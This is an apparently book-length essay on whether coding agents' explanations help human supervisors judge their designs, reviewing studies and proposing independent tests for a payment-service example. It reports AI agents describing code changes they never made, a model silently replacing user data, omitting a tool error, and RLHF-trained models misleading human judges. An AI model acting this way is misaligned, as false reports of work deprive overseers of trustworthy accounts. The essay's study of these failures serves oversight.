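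Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, offer some evidence that training can tie a model's explanations to its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were missing. The correct answers in the training data described the model as it was before training, but its behaviour shifted slightly during training. Where the old and new behaviour differed, its explanations fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on judgements of people's conduct and 63% on refusals. The explanations followed the new behaviour only when the researchers also kept it close to the original. In the model trained this way, changes to the activations that affected its answers tended to affect its explanations in the same way, so the two probably share some computation.

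Others doubt that experiments have shown introspection at all. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for it: the model's report must depend on internal states that can't be inferred from the input, and the model must represent those states as its own, not merely react to them. The paper then re-examines experiments that seemed to show introspection.

In one experiment on introspection, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the input, and it did at least as well as the model, so the task didn't require access to the activations. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers altered the activations of Claude models, which sometimes detected the change. Singh and colleagues repeated this with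 four open models and added cases in which only the prompt pushed the model towards an idea. The models often reported tampering in those cases too, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual rather than that anyone had altered their activations. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude itself and conclude only that the evidence for introspection is insufficient.

A supervisor doesn't need the agent to introspect in this demanding sense, because an explanation that predicts the agent's behaviour is useful whatever its source. But if the builder's advantage is as small as Mayne's experiment suggests, its explanation deserves little extra weight. This is especially true in a new session, where the model has the same parameters but no memory of doing the work. None of these experiments asked a model to explain a design it had built over many hours, so its advantage in that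 case is unknown.

### When people do the predicting

Most of these studies used language models as predictors, but the reader of an agent's explanation is often a person. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, would answer yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Each volunteer saw a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, then guessed GPT-4's answer to the altered version. They guessed again after seeing GPT-4's explanation.

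Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. By Mayne's formula that is a gain of about 5%, although the questions and the model were different from Mayne's. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They always saw the explanation on their second look at a question, so the second look itself may account for part of either increase. With only 28 people, the small rise in accuracy could also be due to chance.

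The volunteers did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the altered question. Some explanations misled them. In one, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that it would call police work dangerous. When Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to language models, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one. The models agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, so results from model predictors may overstate how much an explanation helps a person.

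### Pull requests that don't match their code

A supervisor may care less about an agent's reasons than about what its code does. Sarkar similarly argues that when a model writes a spreadsheet formula, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does and how it works, and that explaining the model's inner workings could just confuse them. The objection that a model keeps no record of its reasoning matters less here because the model can read the formula, though it can still describe it wrongly.

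Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked at how often agents misdescribe their own code changes. They collected 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to fairly popular projects on GitHub. A program gave each description a score between 0 and 1, based on a weighted average of three signals:

- whether its length suits the amount of code in the change (30%);
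- whether the change includes the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests (40%);
- whether its wording suits the type of task, such as fixing a bug (30%).

Two of the researchers also read 600 of the pull requests and labelled each description as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They used these labels to choose a cut-off of 0.61 and counted any pull request that scored below it as a high mismatch. The program found 406 high mismatches, or 1.7% of all the pull requests. The share ranged from 0.4% for an agent called Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

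The researchers then sorted 432 partially aligned or misaligned pull requests by hand. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was a description that claimed changes the agent had not made. Another 22.0% had descriptions that left out significant changes, and 18.8% had only placeholder or generic text. Among Copilot's faulty descriptions, 74.0% claimed changes it had not made.

The figure of 1.7% is not the true rate of wrong descriptions, because the program misses many of them. Its recall was 0.548, which means that it caught only 54.8% of the pull requests that the researchers had labelled misaligned. Its precision was 0.742, so about a quarter of those it flagged were not misaligned. A simple correction allows for both:

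1. Of the 406 flagged pull requests, about 406 × 0.742 = 301 were really misaligned.
2. If those are 54.8% of the total, the total is 301 ÷ 0.548, or about 550.
3. That is 2.4% of the 23,247 pull requests.

Even 2.4% is probably too low. The program flagged about 5% of the 600 descriptions that the researchers read, three times the share it flagged in the whole collection, so it probably caught a smaller share of the misaligned descriptions there. Based on the published rates, it passed roughly 570 of the 600, and 19 of those were misaligned. If the same proportion of passed descriptions were misaligned across the whole collection, the true rate would be about 4.6%. That may be too high, since the sample probably contained more borderline cases than usual. All of these estimates count partially aligned descriptions as aligned, as Gong and colleagues did when they measured how common mismatches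 were.

The program can't detect every kind of false description either. Suppose the agents submit the payment service with the note "prevents double charges by checking a key before each payment, with tests". The note would score well because its length is sensible, the change includes tests, and the wording suits the task, even though the service can still charge a customer twice.

Reviewers seem to have noticed many of the worst cases, but they still merged 115 of the 406 high-mismatch pull requests (28.3%). They merged 80.0% of the others, though the code in the high-mismatch group may also have been worse. For Copilot, they merged only 3.4% of the high-mismatch pull requests. Some of the mismatched descriptions were probably plans that the agent announced and never carried out. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a change isn't empty and to look out for phrases such as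 "I'm starting to work on it".

### Reports of work that nobody did

A model that describes changes it didn't make is falsely reporting completed work. Karvonen and colleagues investigated some related failures. In one, a model made up a file name when the user had not supplied the file it needed. The prompt included a rule to respond with "NO other text", and when the researchers removed it, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The rule was meant to keep the output tidy, but it had kept the model from reporting a problem. A supervisor who tells an agent to return only code may suppress the same kind of warning.

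Another model replaced the user's data with a sine wave while converting a program to MATLAB. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts, but not with R or JavaScript. A user who only checked that the new program ran and drew a graph would have seen nothing wrong.

A report can also be misleading when its result is right. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case from earlier research in which a calculator tool gave a model a wrong answer. The sum was easy enough for the model to do by itself, and it reported the correct answer without mentioning the discrepancy. A reader who took the report as evidence that the calculator worked would have been mistaken, and could have found the problem only by checking the tool's log. An agent's report that its tests passed can mislead in the same way.

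These are individual cases, and the researchers chose some of them for their variety. They show how such reports can arise, but not how often coding agents make them.

### When names override the code

One of the cases shows in detail how a model can misread code that is right in front of it. A user gave Gemma 3 27B a 50-line animation script and asked it to explain the script. It included this function, which returns a random whole number:

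```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The names suggest a number between `min` and `max`, but the code does something else. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, it works like this:

1. `Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1.
2. Multiplying by 10 gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 10.
3. `Math.floor` rounds it down to a whole number from 0 to 9.
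4. Adding 2 gives a whole number from 2 to 11.

Gemma said that the function returns values from 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 out of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, and changed nothing else, it made the mistake only once in 30. They tried other names too:

| Names of the two parameters | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| `max` and `min` | 87% |
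| `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| `a` and `min` | 17% |
| `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| `max` and `offset` | 7% |
| `a` and `b` | 3% |

The mistake was common only when both names suggested the limits of a range. The rest of the script made no difference, since Gemma still got the range wrong 93% of the time when it saw the function alone. A comment explaining what the two parameters do reduced the error rate only to 73%. Gemma was still wrong 43% of the time when the prompt asked it to look for bugs.

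In its explanations, Gemma worked through the code's multiplication, rounding and addition correctly, but then gave a summary that contradicted those steps. The summary gave the wrong range, and a reader who checked only whether Gemma explained each operation correctly would have missed the error.

Odd expressions in code can mislead a model, as names can. Another user showed Gemma code that a program had reconstructed from a finished application, containing the expression `*&a5`. Gemma explained this as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising the code, but it was a by-product of the reconstruction. Gemma gave the same explanation when it saw the expression by itself, so it seems to have been repeating a memorised association rather than reading the surrounding code.

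The `randomNum` script was a user's code, not Gemma's. An agent may describe its own code more accurately, because it can choose names that fit. But it may also describe it less accurately, because a programmer names a function after what it is supposed to do. If an agent writes a function called `chargeOnce` that can charge twice, a later session that relies on the name will wrongly say that the function charges only once, which would be a common-cause error. No study here measures how often this happens with agents' own code.

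### An accurate account of a bad design

If models' explanations were always faithful and their descriptions always accurate, a supervisor would know why the agents had made each choice and what the code did, but she would still have to decide whether the design was sound. The measure that Mayne and colleagues use doesn't assess whether a model's decisions are good. A model could truthfully explain that it based a diagnosis on the patient's age, and that explanation could help people predict its other diagnoses, even if all of those diagnoses were wrong.

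The agents that built the payment service could say, "The service looks for the key, charges the card and then stores the key. We chose that order because an older module used it." Both sentences could be true, and the first gives the order of the steps, which the agents' earlier explanation left out. The service would still have the same fault. The supervisor would have the facts she needs to find it, but she would have to think of the crash herself.

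## Does reading the explanation help people spot a bad design?

If the agents say that the payment service charges the card and then stores the key, some supervisors will think of a crash between the two steps and others will approve the service. To measure how often people catch such flaws, researchers could show them explanations of sound and unsound designs and count how often they approve each. Most experiments have instead used exam questions, puzzles, forecasts and factual claims. These are easier to study because each has a known answer, but judging one answer is a smaller job than judging a system.

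### Why smooth explanations convince people

Psychologists have found that people judge whether a statement is true partly by how easy it is to take in. They are more likely to believe a claim if they have heard it before or if it is clearly printed, although neither makes the claim more likely to be true.

People also overrate how well they understand mechanisms. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. They then tried to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and the drop was larger than for simple facts such as the capitals of countries. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. A supervisor who has just read how the payment service works may have the same illusion until she tries to write down what happens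 after step 3.

Explanations from AI systems can increase trust without improving judgment. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's advice. In several, people trusted the advice more when it came with an explanation, and in one this happened regardless of the explanation's quality. Reading an explanation before forming their own view can also lead people to start from the AI's answer and move too little from it.

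### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied readers who could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. A supervisor with some technical background and little time is in a similar position. The researchers recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

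Each participant saw the answers in one of five forms, with 25 people assigned to each:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's reasoning trace, the full text it generated while working;
- the answer with a short summary of that trace;
- the answer with an argument that it was correct;
- the answer with arguments for and against it.

The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The last column divides the first rate by the second to give the likelihood ratio of a reader's approval, which the paper doesn't calculate.

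| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

These ratios are all low. If they held for software, approval from a reader in the best group would raise a supervisor's confidence in a design from 90% to only 93%.

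Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", which is stronger than their results support. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong ones by 3.8, so it carried some information. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. They also claim that, compared with the answer alone, only the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but their own figures show that the summary did too.

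The explanations helped people much less with rejecting wrong answers, which a supervisor needs to do to catch bad designs. In four of the five groups, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

The sample is too small to rank the formats, since each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even if every judgment were independent, the standard error of a difference between two groups (roughly, the difference to expect by chance) would be about 7 points. The rise in acceptance of right answers with the full trace was about twice that. The fall in acceptance of wrong answers with arguments on both sides was 7.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

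Participants also read arguments written by another model, DeepSeek V3, rather than R1's own defence of its answers. For the one-sided version, V3 was told to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. The difference in authorship may matter less than it seems, since Mayne and colleagues found that an outsider's explanation of a model was nearly as useful as the model's own for predicting its behaviour. A supervisor who asks an agent to justify its design is also making much the same request that V3 received.

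### Finding an explanation helpful

After each judgment, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Based on counts worked out from the published percentages, they found the one-sided argument helpful for 84 of the 100 right answers and 82 of the 100 wrong ones. The ratio is 1.02, so their feeling that they understood was almost no evidence that the answer was right. That ratio is even lower than the invented 1.12 for a convincing account, though participants were rating their understanding rather than their belief.

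Participants called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full trace 56.5% of the time. They felt they learned more from the argument about how R1 had reached its answer. But the trace was R1's own working, while V3 wrote the argument afterwards from R1's answer alone, without solving the problem.

The traces that readers found unhelpful were slightly more informative. Of the 87 answers with such a trace, 49 were wrong, and readers rejected 38 of those. When readers found the trace helpful, they rejected only 8 of 51 wrong answers. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong. The difference therefore does not show that confusion makes people careful.

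The effect of the arguments also depended on how much people knew about a problem. Those who said they might solve it with more time judged 47.4% of answers correctly when they saw the answer alone and 64.0% when they saw arguments for and against. Those who said they already knew the answer were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone but only 61.5% with arguments on both sides. A well-written objection may have led some of them to abandon a correct view, though these groups must be small, since few people could solve such problems at sight.

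### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

Explanations helped far more in an experiment with the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions each. Participants saw ChatGPT-5's answer to each question before choosing their own. Six of the model's answers were right and four were wrong. One group of 20 saw only these answers, and three other groups of 20 also saw additional information.

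| What participants saw | Accuracy | Agreed with right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With a human expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

A participant who always copied the model would have scored 60%, and only the group that saw the model's explanations beat that. This group corrected 47.5% of the model's wrong answers, so it can have accepted at most 52.5% of them. The likelihood ratio of its approval was therefore at least 1.7, higher than any in Palod's experiment. Even so, the group left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

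Groups of 20 are small, but a 24-point gap in accuracy is hard to attribute to chance. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time by themselves, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Seeing the answer did not raise their confidence, but seeing the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth's volunteers likewise gained more confidence than accuracy from GPT-4's explanations.

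In a second experiment with the puzzles, researchers split 100 people into five groups. The four groups with an AI's help did far better than the group without it, but nothing the researchers added to the AI's answer improved accuracy significantly. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group. Those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, though that difference was not quite statistically significant.

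### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld have a theory that might reconcile these results. They argue that an explanation helps someone decide only as far as it lets them verify the answer. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. The check works whether or not the AI found the exit that way, so on this theory a faithful explanation is no better for verifying the answer than an unfaithful one.

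To support the theory, they list 29 results from earlier experiments. For each, they note whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 cases the answer to both questions was no, and in 5 it was yes. In the other 3, the explanation did not allow verification and the pair still did better than either alone, but they did so even without the explanation.

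The fit is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were public. Later experiments are a fairer test.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a table of facts, such as the student's age and weekly study time, and a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Some got no explanation of the prediction, while others read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one. No explanation could let them verify the answer, because facts like study time don't settle whether a student passed.

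As the theory predicts, none of the explanations improved accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they read the neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive version had less effect on agreement, perhaps because readers found its language exaggerated. Since a neutral explanation can also sway people, a supervisor can't protect herself just by distrusting agents that boast. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement came on cases where the AI was wrong.

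Palod's results fit too, since the researchers chose problems that their participants could not easily check, and the gains were small.

It is less clear whether verifiability explains the gain on LSAT questions. These explanations seem verifiable, because an LSAT question contains all the information a reader needs and a patient reader can compare each step with the text. But Fok and Weld classed explanations of logical reasoning questions as not allowing verification, based on the experiment by Bansal and colleagues that supplied Cohen and colleagues' expert explanations. If verifiability does explain the gain, it is also unclear why the experts' explanations helped so much less than ChatGPT-5's. The model's may have covered the steps more fully, but Cohen and colleagues didn't test this.

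Marusich and colleagues cite a less encouraging earlier experiment with LSAT questions, in which a language model was right half the time and people who had its help scored 4% below the model alone. The theory is still plausible, and it could help a supervisor choose which explanations to ask for. But it needs a way to decide in advance which explanations are verifiable, because otherwise anyone can reclassify a task to fit the result.

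### When the evidence is one click away

Readers who can verify an answer may not do so. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people used a fact-checking AI system. For each of eight claims, the system gave a verdict and a level of certainty, and participants could click to read the two documents behind the verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of why the system was more or less certain. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research.

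Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when they had an explanation to read, and went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. This is a sensible way to save time if readers can tell when an explanation is bad. The defence of the delivery charge had no visible flaw, so a shop owner who worked this way would have had no reason to look further.

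People who trusted the system more tended to rely on its explanations, and people who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents. The experiment can't show whether the trust or the reliance came first. A pilot study suggests that time also matters. The first volunteers had no time limit and only had to say whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then added a time limit and changed the question so that participants would pay attention to the system. A reviewer with many pull requests to approve in a day works under conditions closer to the later version.

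Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that gave participants links to sources instead of the documents themselves. Participants opened one or more of the links only 22 to 28% of the time, yet they relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources. The links may have worked mainly by signalling which answers were credible. The researchers had vetted those sources, but nobody has vetted the file names and line numbers that a coding agent cites, so a supervisor who doesn't open the files can't tell whether they support the agent's claims. If the agent quotes the relevant lines of code beside each claim, using a script to copy them exactly, she can at least read them without opening the files.

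### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Palod and colleagues suspect that one-sided explanations persuade people because developers train models to give responses that users like. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. A model could raise its score by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

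In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues claimed to show that ordinary training can produce the second effect. They trained models on questions about long stories and on programming problems, and had people judge the results. After training, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that faults in the experiment may explain much of this. The reward model had no access to the stories, so it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones and could reward only arguments that sounded good. The language model received only the opening of each story. Relying on GPT-4o's judgment, the critics estimate that about 86 to 88% of these openings lacked the information needed to answer the question, so in those cases the model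 could do little except guess and argue well.

The critics re-ran one of the experiments on stories with the full text and a newer language model, which they also asked to reason before it answered. This reversed the original result. Accuracy rose to more than 70%, and the model no longer raised its score without getting more answers right. However, the critics had changed several things at once. When they kept the new model but cut the stories short again, the model learned little, but the misleading pattern did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They also did not repeat the part of the study in which people judged the answers.

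Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real human evaluators often work with limited information too. The first author added that judges in earlier research on debates between AI systems had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine, and that Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the restriction. Wen and colleagues' reply is partly convincing for coding agents, because a supervisor who rates an agent's designs without reading the code also lacks most of the relevant information. If developers trained agents on such ratings, they would be rewarding designs that sound good.

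The programming experiment is the closest of these studies to the supervisor's situation because people were judging code. Training rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, and the trained models wrote denser programs that more often misled the human judges. The critics also faulted this experiment because the model did not see the whole problem about 35% of the time, and because a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But they did not re-run it, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect. They also accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. It is still unknown how strong the effect is in today's coding agents.

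### From single answers to designs

Judging whether a design is sound is harder than following a route through a maze. An AI can show that a maze has a way out by drawing the route, but if it says there is no way out, the reader has to search the maze or take its word. "The service never charges a customer twice" is like the claim that there is no way out, because it means that no sequence of retries, crashes and lost replies ends in a second charge. The agents can describe what happens when a payment goes smoothly, and the supervisor can check every line of that description, but she will have checked only one sequence.

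The opposite claim is easy to demonstrate. The crash between steps 3 and 4 can lead to a second charge, and a supervisor can trace this through the code in a few minutes. This is a better reason to ask agents for arguments against their designs than the small differences between the groups in Palod's experiment.

A model that has to produce objections will produce some even when nothing is wrong. In the paper's example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. V3, listing reasons the answer might be wrong, wrote that forgetting a factor of one half would give a different result, though R1 had not forgotten it. The equivalent for the payment service would be a warning that the database might fail under heavy load. An objection is more useful to a supervisor if she asks the agents for a specific sequence of events and what the customer would pay at the end of it.

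Asking for objections would not have exposed the misreading of the £50 rule, because the agents believed they had applied it correctly. A list of objections that leaves out the crash also would not show that the service survives one. But if the agents do name the crash, the supervisor can have someone trigger it on a test copy and count the charges, rather than having to judge how convincing their explanation is.

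## How can a claim about the design be tested without trusting the model?

A supervisor can stop the payment service after a charge and check how much the customer paid. The result doesn't depend on how well the agents write. Most explanations contain several claims that she can check this way, once she has worked out what would count against each one.

### Turning an account into tests

The procedure has five steps:

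1. Pick one claim from the account.
2. Work out something observable that would be different if the claim were false.
3. Write down what the claim predicts.
4. Run the check where the builder can't affect the result.
5. Compare the result with the prediction.

*Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026), a chapter of an online textbook on designing computer hardware with AI, requires a check to be able to reject a claim and not merely restate it. Asking the agents whether the service really charges once fails that requirement. The second step is usually the hardest, and with some claims it can't be done at all:

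| Claim in the account | What would happen if it were false |
|---|---|
| Every request carries a key | The log of incoming requests contains one without a key |
| The service looks up the key before charging | A repeated request leads to a second charge |
| The service charges each payment exactly once | Some sequence of crashes and retries leads to two charges, or to none |
| Delivery does not depend on the discount service | Delivery prices fail when someone switches the discount service off |
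| The design is clean and modular | Nothing in particular |

To test the last claim, the supervisor has to ask for a narrower one, such as "adding a second card company will change only the payment module". Someone can then make that change in a copy of the code and list the files it modified.

She writes the prediction down first because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. The agents could respond to two charges by saying that "exactly once" never covered crashes. Writing "one charge, even if the service stops at any point" beforehand rules out that excuse and provides the missing specification.

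An account can leave out the case that matters, so the list of cases to check shouldn't come only from what the agents wrote. *Checking AI explanations*, a short lesson for people learning the Rust programming language, uses a function that finds the largest number in a list. It tells students to check whether the explanation covers an empty list and repeated maximum values, and whether the function returns the number or its position. A supervisor can ask similar questions about any system without knowing where the fault is. For a service, they include what happens when a request arrives twice, arrives late or stops halfway.

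### Stopping the service between two steps

For the payment service, the supervisor needs a test copy and a stand-in for the card company. The stand-in is a small program that accepts charges and writes each one to a log that the agents can't edit. An engineer then does the following:

1. Send a £45 payment with a new key.
2. Have the stand-in log the charge but hold back its reply. The service has now charged the card and has not yet stored the key.
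3. Kill the service and restart it.
4. Send the same payment with the same key, as the shop would, and let the stand-in reply normally.
5. Count the charges in the stand-in's log.

The agents' claim predicts one charge. The log shows two, so the claim is false.

The engineer has to count payments in the stand-in's log because the service's own database would contain only one. The first attempt stopped before it stored anything, so an agent that checked the database could truthfully report a single payment.

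The engineer should also run the steps without killing the service. That run should produce one charge. If it produces two, the stand-in may be logging everything twice, and the crash test's result would not be evidence about the design.

### Two requests at once, and a repair

The service can charge twice even if nothing crashes. Suppose the shop waits five seconds for a reply, gives up and sends the request again while the service is still working on the original. Call the two requests A and B:

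1. A looks for the key and doesn't find it.
2. B looks for the key and doesn't find it either.
3. A charges the card.
4. B charges the card.
5. Both store the key.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which request gets to each step first. It is hard to reproduce by chance but easy with the stand-in. The engineer sends A, has the stand-in hold back its reply, sends B and counts the charges. This result also means the agents can't claim they meant "exactly once unless something crashes", because nothing crashed.

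One repair changes the order of the steps and passes the key on to the card company:

1. Receive the request with its key.
2. Look for the key in the database. If it is there and marked "finished", return the earlier result and stop.
3. If it is not there, store it and mark it "pending".
4. Ask the card company to charge the card, and send the key with the request. The card company charges once for each key and answers any repeat with the original result.
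5. Mark the key "finished" and reply to the shop.

The card company's rule prevents the second charge. The "pending" mark is there in case the shop never retries after a crash, since it leaves a record that someone may have paid. The table gives the number of charges for each design, including the swapped order that would let a customer have the goods for free:

| Design | Killed just before the charge | Killed just after the charge | Two requests at once |
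|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, then store the key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Store the key, then charge | 0 | 1 | 1 or 2, depending on timing |
| Repaired | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An engineer who killed the service only just after the charge would have passed the swapped design.

The repaired design passes partly because the engineer programmed the stand-in to recognise keys. A real card company might delete a key after a day, and a shop that retried after a weekend would then charge the customer again. So the engineer has to repeat the tests on the card company's test system, and find out how long the company keeps each key and how long the shop goes on retrying. Even then, the tests cover only the sequences that somebody tried. *Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* opens with a 1970 remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

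### Which errors each kind of test can catch

Killing the service deliberately is an example of **fault injection**, in which engineers cause failures such as crashes, lost replies or full disks to see how the system responds. It catches mistakes in failure handling that may take months to appear in normal use. It works much better when the engineer chooses when the failure happens. If a payment takes 1.5 seconds and the dangerous gap lasts 10 milliseconds, a kill at a random moment during the payment has a 1 in 150 chance of hitting the gap. A hundred random kills would all miss it about half the time, since (149/150)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51.

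An **example test** runs the system on one input and compares the output with an expected answer, which comes from a source called the oracle. In their test of the £50 rule, the agents based the expected answer on their own misreading. If they had based it on the owner's old receipts, it would have included a delivery charge, and the test would have caught the mistake. An example test with an independent oracle is good at catching misunderstood requirements, but only for the examples someone chose.

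In a **property-based test**, a person states a rule and a program generates thousands of inputs to look for one that breaks it. No one has to work out the right answer for each input. For the delivery service, the rule could be that two customers who pay the same amount for their goods pay the same for delivery. The program would find that a £60 basket with a £15 voucher gets free delivery while a £45 basket doesn't. These tests catch cases that nobody would think to write down. But the rule can be wrong, just as a single expected answer can. If the agents had written the rule, they would have based it on list prices, and their code would have passed.

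A **differential test** gives the same inputs to two systems and compares the outputs. If the shop had an older system, the owner could replay last month's orders through both and list every order with a different total. This would expose the misread delivery rule without the owner having to specify how totals should be calculated. The owner would still have to decide which total is right in each case, because the older system may be wrong. The test can't detect faults that both systems share.

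**Mutation testing** measures the tests themselves. A tool makes many copies of the program, plants one small fault in each, such as a deleted line or a changed number, and runs the tests on every copy. Suppose it plants 40 faults in the payment service. Four make no difference to what the service does, so no test could catch them. The tests fail on 27 of the other 36:

mutation score = faults caught ÷ faults that change behaviour = 27 ÷ 36 = 75%

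The nine changes that survived are useful because they can reveal gaps in the tests. For example, if one of them reverses the order of the charge and the storing of the key, and every test still passes, then no test covers a crash between those steps.

The score also gives a rough estimate of how often wrong code passes. If real faults were like planted ones, 25% of wrong designs would pass these tests. With 99% of right designs passing, as in the earlier calculation, the likelihood ratio would be 0.99 ÷ 0.25, or about 4, and a pass would raise the supervisor's confidence from 90% to 97%. But a misread requirement differs from a planted fault because the tests can contain the same misreading as the code. The agents' delivery tests could catch every planted fault and score 100%, because any change to the code would make it disagree with the misreading. They would still pass code that charges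 the wrong amount for delivery.

### When the builder writes the tests

Agents usually write tests along with their code, so it matters how often the tests share the code's mistakes. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models wrote programs for Python tasks, and the researchers kept faulty ones. Tests that a model wrote before any code caught 25% of the faults, while tests that it wrote after its own faulty code caught about 14%. Prompting the model to reason step by step had no apparent effect.

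If tests catch only 14% of the faulty programs in the experiment, passing them is almost worthless as evidence. Assuming 99% of correct programs pass, as do 86% of the faulty ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.15, close to the invented 1.12 for a convincing account. If the tests catch 25%, the ratio is 1.32. Ordinary faults would probably give better figures, because the faults in the experiment were hard to find. Konstantinou and colleagues dropped any program that failed more than half of the reference tests, and for each task they kept the one that failed the fewest. The models were also mostly small.

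Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, looked at real bugs instead. They took 318 methods (small units of code) from 17 Java projects, each in a buggy and a repaired version, and had 11 models write tests for them. They call a test "misguided" if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the repaired one. One method was meant to check whether two pieces of text are the same, regardless of how the program stores them. The buggy version treated "abc" and "abc" as different if they were stored differently. A model given this code wrote a test requiring that result. An engineer who later fixed the bug would see the test fail, and might undo the fix.

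Models that saw buggy code wrote more misguided tests than models that saw the repaired code, and fewer tests that found the bug. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model describe what the method was meant to do, then write tests from that description alone. Adding a description didn't help much when the model could still see the buggy code.

This probably works because a method's name and context often indicate its purpose. Gemma misdescribed `randomNum` because it relied on the names instead of the arithmetic, though relying on names is useful here. But a model couldn't infer from the code that the shop owner meant £50 after discounts.

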